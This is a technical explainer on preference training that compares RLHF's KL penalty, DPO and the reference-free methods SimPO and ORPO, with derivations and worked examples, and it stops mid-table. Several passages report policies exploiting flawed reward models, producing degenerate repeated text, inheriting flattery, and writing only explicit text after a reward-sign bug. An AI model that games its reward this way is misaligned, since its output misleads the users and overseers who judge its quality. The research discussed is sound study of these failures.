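# Preference training with and without a reference model: DPO, SimPO and ORPO

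## What is the reference model, and what is it meant to preserve?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and train the model to favor it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a widely used method for this stage. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, compares the model being trained with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the same model from just before preference training. Two later methods, SimPO (simple preference optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), don't use a reference model, which saves memory and computation. Whether omitting it also has drawbacks depends on what the reference model does. Its purpose is easiest to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),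 an older procedure whose objective DPO optimizes without reinforcement learning.

### How a language model scores a response

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

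The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. This product becomes tiny over hundreds of tokens, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09 and a natural log-probability of about −2.4. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding tokens never raises the total. For example, 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each have a total log-probability of about −45. A good long response will therefore often have a lower log-probability than a bad short one. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

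Training shapes these probabilities in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of unlabeled text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervised because the text itself supplies the right answers. The resulting base model contains most of the finished system's knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. For example, when the base model GPT-3 was asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it produced more story-writing assignments. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on example responses, often written by people, to produce the SFT model. The third stage is preference training.

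The training stages after pretraining are small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models, reports about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for learning human preferences and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For the largest model, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, supervised fine-tuning 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60. The later stages used less than 2 percent of the computation and a narrow set of prompts, yet they reshaped a model that had learned from a large part of the written internet. This helps explain why developers wanted something to limit the damage these stages could do.

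### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response and a dispreferred response, usually written y_w and y_l for "winner" and "loser". Comparisons are easier to collect than ratings. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, initially asked labelers to rate responses from 1 to 10 but stopped, partly because the ratings drifted as the labelers got used to the model's improving output.

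To train on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them to scores. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards like this:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, both responses are equally likely to be chosen. At a margin of 1, the preferred response is chosen 73 percent of the time, and at a margin of 3, 95 percent. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the margin, so a preference pair shows which response is better but not whether either is good.

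In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model learns r from the pairs by minimizing −log σ(margin). The preferences in these pairs are noisy. For example, the labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π_θ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

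where the first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself generates, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In training, the penalty comes down to simple bookkeeping: the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts β times the logarithm of policy probability over reference probability. The coefficient β works as a price. A response that the policy has made ten times likelier than the reference did costs 2.3β in reward.

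Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides direct evidence for the concern about accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained several summarizing policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further improvement but people liked the summaries less, and with the most, its scores were negatively correlated with human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test where the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive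 a passage sounded, and the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also gave gibberish, which suggests that the reference model was keeping the text in coherent English.

If unreliable rewards are the main danger, the penalty should matter less where rewards can be trusted, and practice fits this. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty toward a reference as of 2026. But many developers who train models on problems with checkable answers have dropped it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples, and explains that rewards based on checkable answers are much harder to over-optimize. When his own group trained an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses milder but also lowered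 the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

Collapse is a separate problem that a better reward model would not fix. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, the policy with the highest average reward always gives the top-scoring response, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy is a reweighted copy of the reference. Each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The policy therefore keeps variety from the reference, and keeps more of it when β is large.

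It is less certain how much the penalty preserves in practice. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that, in planning problems, diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, provided the starting model is already capable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only counteracts the objective's pressure toward collapse and doesn't remove it, so the outcome depends on tuning β. For InstructGPT, the workable range of β was narrow. Human ratings were best around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

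### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetrical, and the direction matters for what the reference model protects. The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, an average over responses sampled from the policy. The forward KL swaps the two models and averages over responses sampled from the reference:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] \qquad \text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

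In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model splits its probability almost evenly between A and B and hardly ever gives C. One policy has nearly stopped giving B, and another has moved half its probability to C.

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that abandons B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
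| Policy that adopts C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

For the policy that nearly stops producing B, the reverse KL is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.50) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.49) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.01), or 0.66 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.62. Reverse KL heavily penalizes shifting probability to C, a response the reference would almost never produce, but only lightly penalizes losing B. If the policy drops B entirely and moves its probability to A, the reverse KL rises only to 0.68, while the forward KL becomes infinite. An RLHF penalty therefore guards strongly against strange new output but only weakly against the loss of behaviors the reference model had.

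Estimating the reverse KL requires new samples from the policy as it changes during training, whereas the forward KL can be estimated from responses collected once from the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a forward KL, with the training data in place of the reference model. Lambert shows that its loss differs from this KL only by a constant. Even with new samples, the reverse KL is easy to get wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that some common ways of using a correct estimate of it in training bias the model's updates and can make training unstable.

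Two papers rank reverse-KL and forward-KL penalties differently, but both may well be right, because the first result concerns retention and the second concerns performance on the training task. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained on checkable problems with a reverse-KL penalty later solved only about 85 percent of the out-of-domain problems they had solved before, and a forward-KL penalty did better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL did better for mathematical reasoning with a small model, probably because forward KL kept the output too random for the task.

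"Close to the reference" is a loose phrase. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a reverse KL of 10 on one of their tasks, which makes a typical response about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. Over continuations of 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

### What the reference holds in place

Ziegler and colleagues measured drift from a pretrained model, which they had trained further on books for their style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, and this became the norm. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the standard setting. The choice is convenient because the policy starts as the SFT model, so the penalty starts at zero. But the penalty protects the base model only indirectly, and it does nothing to restore what supervised fine-tuning has already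 erased.

In the InstructGPT results, scores fell at both training stages. The scores below are for the largest models on two reading-comprehension tests: DROP, with no worked examples in the prompt, and SQuADv2, with worked examples included.

| | DROP | SQuADv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (GPT-3) | 27.5 | 69.8 |
| SFT model | 15.8 | 65.9 |
| After RLHF with KL penalty | 13.1 | 52.0 |
| After RLHF with KL penalty and pretraining text | 15.2 | 69.9 |

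The SFT model already scored far below the base model on DROP, but most of the fall on SQuADv2 came later, with the penalty switched on. This split between stages is approximate, because reinforcement learning started from an SFT model trained a little differently from the one in the table. OpenAI's researchers called such losses an "alignment tax". They tried to remove it on a smaller model by measuring drift directly from the pretrained model and raising β to 100 times its usual value. The reward dropped sharply, and the two abilities still did not fully recover. Continuing to train on some pretraining text during reinforcement learning worked better, restoring performance fully on SQuADv2 but not on DROP. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts. If those prompts contain few reading-comprehension questions, the penalty increases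 little when that skill decays.

Studies of DPO and its successors mostly track gains and losses with other tests. Three of them recur:

- AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality, with a strong language model judging how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed competitor.
- GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems.
- MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

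The penalty also makes no distinction between good and bad habits. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions staying near "a known safe policy" as one motive for a reference, but that motive depends on the reference model being known to be safe, since the policy inherits its faults along with its virtues. Suppose the SFT model is nine times as likely to open an answer with flattery as without it, and the reward model scores both versions equally. Because the rewards are equal, both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, and the ratio stays at nine to one whatever the value of β. The plain version would need a reward advantage of 2.2β to become as likely as the flattering one.

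The penalty does little to ensure good conduct, as a coding error in the work of Ziegler and colleagues showed. The error reversed the reward during an overnight run, but the penalty still kept the output close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

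## How does DPO build the reference model into its loss?

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty, which is reward minus β times the reverse KL. They rearrange it into a loss that developers can compute on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model, new samples from the policy throughout training, or a running estimate of how far the policy has moved. The loss still uses the reference model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses in each pair.

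### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts by finding the best possible policy for a known reward. For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimize, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

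This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't sum to one over all responses. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z(x), produces a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so only the KL term can change. That term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

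This formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the reference model and rewards 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1, the normalizing constant Z(x) is 0.5 + 0.4e + 0.1e², or about 2.33.

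| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal policy | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Log of optimal over reference | −0.84 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

Each value in the bottom row is the original reward minus log Z(x), which is 0.84 here. The optimal policy and the reference model therefore determine the rewards up to a constant.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need the constant. It uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

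$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ. Each response then has an implicit reward, which depends only on its log-probabilities under the two models:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

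Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, which means minimizing the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO uses the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, but replaces the reward model's output with the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, an implicit reward can match any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy, so the substitution loses no generality.

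*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that other convex functions of the same difference can replace the logistic function. Using a squared function gives identity preference optimization (IPO).

In the intended procedure, the reference model also generates the pairs of responses that people compare. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets of responses from another model. When no suitable SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference, so that it at least resembles the source of the data. They did this for their dialogue experiments.

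### What "implicit KL constraint" means

Papers often describe DPO as imposing a KL constraint implicitly. Training doesn't compute a KL divergence or generate text from the policy. The loss function in the code published by Rafailov and colleagues takes the log-probabilities of the paired responses under both the policy and the reference model, a record of which response in each pair was preferred, and β.

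The reference model is frozen, so its two log-probabilities for a pair never change. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that running the reference model separately from training would make DPO as memory-efficient as a method without one, though standard implementations don't do this.

The two numbers matter only through their difference. Let Δ_θ be the policy's log-probability gap, log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x), and Δ_ref the same gap for the reference. The loss for one pair is then

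$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

and β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) is the margin. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference's part as a constant offset for each example.

The KL constraint is implicit in the sense that the derivation assumes a policy that already has the best balance between reward and KL. The trained policy would have that balance if training found the exact minimum of the loss, with accurate preference probabilities for all possible responses. But real training stops after a limited number of steps and typically uses two responses per prompt. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during optimization.

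Early in training there is a closer resemblance to a penalty. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around a margin m of zero, which for DPO gives

$$-\log \sigma(m) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

"Generalized Preference Optimization" approximates DPO's loss near the reference model as a sum of three terms, the first of which is constant. The second term favors widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference model. The third penalizes the square of any change in that gap, in either direction. The paper shows that the gradient of the reverse KL divergence has the same form as the gradient of this squared penalty, but averages over responses from the policy instead of responses in the dataset. DPO's penalty therefore does not directly constrain the policy on responses that the dataset lacks.

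The approximation is also misleading at larger margins. It has a minimum at m = 2, whereas the true loss for a single labeled pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so its gradient always pushes the margin up. The average loss can have a minimum if a pair appears many times with conflicting labels. For example, if 73 percent of the labels favor the same response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.

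### The reference as a weight on each pair

The gradient, which determines each training update, makes the reference's role more precise. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the reference terms drop out of the rest because they are constants:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big]$$

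Training follows the negative of this gradient, so each pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. The reference appears only in the weight, a number between 0 and 1. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares this gradient with that of the same loss without a reference. Removing the reference changes the weight to σ(−βΔ_θ) but leaves the direction the same, so for a single pair the reference affects only the size of the update. Across a batch, it can also affect the direction of the overall update, because the weights determine how much each pair contributes.

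Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) call the reference a "data weight adjuster" in *Pre-DPO*. In standard DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Without a reference, and with β at 0.1, a pair whose preferred response is already 20 units of log-probability ahead starts with a weight of 0.12, while a pair whose preferred response is 20 units behind starts at 0.88. A reference-free loss of this kind concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, whereas DPO measures progress from where the model began. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this correction, the loss could credit the policy for responses that were likely before training.

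Because DPO measures the policy's progress from the reference model, it can weaken the training signal too early when the reference favors the worse response. Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1, where the log-probability gap between the better and worse responses is −3 under the reference and −1 under the policy. The policy still gives the worse response the higher probability, but its margin over the reference is already 2, so the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 0.12. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.73. They call this "premature satisfaction" and propose treating negative reference gaps as zero.

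Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured the gap for three reference models built on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 preference pairs with scores from GPT-4. Even for the model with the fewest negative gaps, which had already had preference training, about 45 percent were negative. After DPO, the policy's implicit reward can therefore rank many pairs correctly that its probabilities rank wrongly. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports that in one model trained with β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72 percent of held-out pairs correctly, while the policy's own log-probabilities ranked only about 50 percent correctly.

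Some of these negative gaps probably reflect response length rather than errors in ranking quality, since longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. Subtracting the reference gap removes part of this effect, as Meng and colleagues also observe. A loss without a reference model must handle length another way.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that DPO's equivalence to RLHF fails when the optimal policy has a negative gap. The formula for the optimal policy implies that its gap equals the reference gap plus the difference in reward divided by β. With a reference gap of −20, a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal gap is −10, so the best policy under the RLHF objective still favors the worse response. But the derivation of the equivalence doesn't require a positive gap, and they accept that RLHF itself produces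 a policy with this fault. Their result is better read as a weakness that both methods share when the reference is poor. The methods do differ when each pair has a single label, because DPO then has no target gap and keeps increasing the gap, with ever smaller gradient weights.

The reference matters less when its gaps are small. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the original UltraFeedback responses with the trained model's own, and found that the reference gaps for the model's own responses varied less and averaged closer to zero. The weights with and without a reference are then similar, which the paper uses to justify dropping the reference. *AlphaDPO* (2024) instead treats dropping the reference as replacing it with one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The probability this reference gives a response depends only on the response's length. If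 the loss also averages scores over length, it becomes the SimPO loss up to a constant.

Pan and colleagues tested the weighting idea by choosing a reference that differs from the starting policy. They first ran ordinary preference training, then returned to the original model and trained it again with DPO, using the finished model as the reference. Pairs that the finished model had learned well therefore started the second run with weights above 0.5. If its gap on a pair had grown by 20, for example, the starting weight at β = 0.1 would be 0.88. The second run improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points, a modest gain that shows a reference can help without being the model's starting point.

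### What happens without any weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, giving every pair the same weight. When they asked the resulting model to summarize Reddit posts, it produced strings of "when when when". They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless.

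This probably happens because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. With a constant weight, training can keep improving its objective by making the dispreferred response less likely, long after the model has learned the preference. This also damages the model's other outputs, because all responses depend on the same parameters.

The unlikelihood method's failure in this experiment suggests that updates need to shrink as the policy improves on a pair. It doesn't show whether a reference model has to control the shrinking, although it is sometimes taken as evidence for one. The method lacks the whole weight, not just the reference's part of it, and the reference-free weight σ(−βΔ_θ) also shrinks as the policy improves. The evidence is also limited because Rafailov and colleagues print only two samples.

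### Two policies with the same loss

The fading weights don't determine the final values of the two probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the dispreferred response −18, and β is 0.1. The table compares two policies that training might produce.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Change from reference | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
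| Reference (start of training) | −20 | −18 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Policy 1 | −15 | −23 | +5 and −5 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Policy 2 | −25 | −33 | −5 and −15 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

For policy 1 the margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1.0. For policy 2 it is 0.1 × (−5 − (−15)) = 1.0. Both have the same loss, and the next update gives the pair the same weight. Yet the preferred response is about 150 times more likely under policy 1 than under the reference, and about 150 times less likely under policy 2, so its probability differs by a factor of about 22,000 between the two policies.

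This happens because Z(x) cancels. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes anything that affects both equally, so adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. Policy 2 makes both responses less likely, and since probabilities must sum to one, other responses become more likely. The loss for this pair has no term for those other responses. An RLHF penalty would cover them because it averages over the policy's own responses. Outcomes like policy 2, which researchers call likelihood displacement, are common in practice.

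### What β controls

In the RLHF objective, β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the margin, so it sets how much the gap between the two responses must grow before a pair's weight becomes small. The weight falls to 0.27 when the gap has grown by 1/β, and to about 0.05 when it has grown by 3/β.

| β | Growth in gap at weight 0.27 | Growth in gap at weight 0.05 |
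|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 |

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and Liu and colleagues tried values including 0.01. If the log-odds between the two responses grow by 30, the odds are multiplied by about ten trillion. But if that change is spread evenly over two responses of 200 tokens each, each token in the preferred response becomes only about 8 percent likelier and each token in the dispreferred response about 7 percent less likely.

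A smaller β therefore allows larger changes, just as a weaker KL penalty would, but no value of β sets a limit. DPO's weight approaches zero without reaching it, so the loss always pushes the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses wider. In the form that Tang and colleagues give, IPO's loss is (m − 1)², where the margin m is β times the gap's growth relative to the reference model, so the push stops at a margin of 1 and reverses beyond it. With β at 0.1 and a gap that has grown by 30, IPO pulls the growth back toward 10, while DPO continues to push it up with a weight of 0.05. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) concludes that IPO's squared loss keeps the policy's log-probability gaps near the reference's, and that the minimum of the DPO loss does not.

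## How do SimPO and ORPO work without a reference model?

For each pair of responses, the DPO loss subtracts the reference model's log-probability gap from the policy's gap, Δ_θ. The simplest way to drop the reference model is to skip this subtraction, so that the loss becomes −log σ(βΔ_θ). This loss works poorly on its own, partly because it handles differences in response length badly. SimPO changes it by averaging log-probabilities over tokens and adding a fixed margin. ORPO and a related method, CPO (contrastive preference optimization), add a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

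### SimPO

Meng and colleagues define the reward of a response as its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant β. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response and m for the difference in reward between the two responses, the SimPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m - \gamma)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

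Averaging the log-probability over tokens keeps long responses from scoring badly just because they are long. A response of 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a total log-probability of about −45, while one of 50 tokens with probability 0.6 each has about −26. The short response has the higher total even though each of its tokens is less probable, but the long one has the higher average (−0.22 against −0.51). Meng and colleagues also argue that the average is close to the quantity that guides text generation, whereas DPO's reward depends on a reference model that isn't used during generation.

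The constant β only scales the reward, since SimPO has no KL penalty for it to weight. Its values look large next to DPO's because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. For two responses of 200 tokens, a β of 2 multiplies the gap in total log-probability by 0.01, just as a β of 0.01 does in DPO. Meng and colleagues used values of 2.0 and 2.5 in their main experiments.

The constant γ is the target margin. A pair's gradient weight is 0.5 when the preferred response's reward exceeds the dispreferred response's by γ. Without γ, the weight would be 0.5 when the two rewards were equal. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.5 when the preferred response's average log-probability is higher by 0.5, which makes a typical token in it about 1.65 times as likely as one in the dispreferred response. The loss keeps falling as the difference in reward grows beyond γ, whereas IPO's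 squared loss rises beyond its own target.

The gradient has the same form as DPO's, with two changes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\gamma - m)\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

The weight σ(γ − m) depends only on the current policy, and SimPO divides the gradient for each response by the response's length. DPO doesn't divide by length, and Meng and colleagues suggest that long responses can therefore dominate its updates.

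The SimPO paper removes length normalization and the target margin in turn to measure how much each contributes. The test used two versions of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. For Mistral-Base, the base model was fine-tuned on a public set of conversations and then trained on UltraFeedback. For Mistral-Instruct, the developer's released chat model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge model's bias toward long answers.

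| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| Full SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| Without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| With γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Most of SimPO's benefit disappears without length normalization. The gain over the starting model shrinks from 13.1 points to 3.5 on Mistral-Base, and from 15.0 to 2.0 on Mistral-Instruct. The margin, γ, matters less, especially on Mistral-Instruct. But the best γ for that model was only 0.3, compared with 1.6 for Mistral-Base, so setting it to zero was a small change.

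Meng and colleagues attribute the damage to longer preferred responses, whose total log-probability usually starts far below that of the rejected response. The loss can only close this gap by inflating the probabilities of tokens in long texts. Their measurements fit this explanation. Without normalization, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for full SimPO and 0.59 for DPO, and the trained models produced long, repetitive passages. But length can't be the whole explanation. Removing normalization made answers about 26 percent longer on Mistral-Base, but about 6 percent shorter on Mistral-Instruct, where the win rate fell just as sharply.

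The target margin, γ, needs tuning. As Meng and colleagues raised it, SimPO's reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. A larger γ also tended to lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

### ORPO

Supervised fine-tuning on good replies to a prompt also makes similar but worse replies more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small open model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses from a public set of dialogues, and the log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses rose too. ORPO therefore keeps ordinary supervised fine-tuning and adds a penalty for the dispreferred response.

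Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to start from the base model and to replace both supervised fine-tuning and preference training with a single stage. A reference model would be awkward here because the natural choice would be the base model, which doesn't reliably answer requests. Keeping the policy near it would work against the supervised term, which trains the policy to answer them.

The loss uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, p_θ(y | x), which is the exponential of the average log-probability. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a p of 0.2 gives 0.25. ORPO combines a supervised term with λ times a term for the ratio of the two odds:

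$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,/\,(1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x))}{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,/\,(1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x))}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\,\delta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

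where δ = 1/(1 + odds ratio). (Hong and colleagues print the odds-ratio part without its minus sign.) The factor δ resembles DPO's weight: it is 0.5 when the odds are equal and shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The factors 1/(1 − p) grow as a response becomes more likely, from 1.1 at p = 0.1 to 10 at p = 0.9. The supervised part has no such weight, so its pull on the preferred response doesn't fade when the policy already ranks the pair correctly.

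When λ is small, the supervised part dominates. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −20 and the dispreferred one −18, as at the start of the earlier two-policy example, and each is ten tokens long. With λ = 0.1, the coefficient for raising the preferred response's average log-probability is 1.06, and the coefficient for lowering the dispreferred response's is 0.07, about a sixteenth as large. With λ = 1, they are 1.65 and 0.67. In DPO, the two coefficients are always equal.

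An experiment by Hong and colleagues with Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback shows the effect of this balance:

| λ | Preferred log-probability | Dispreferred log-probability |
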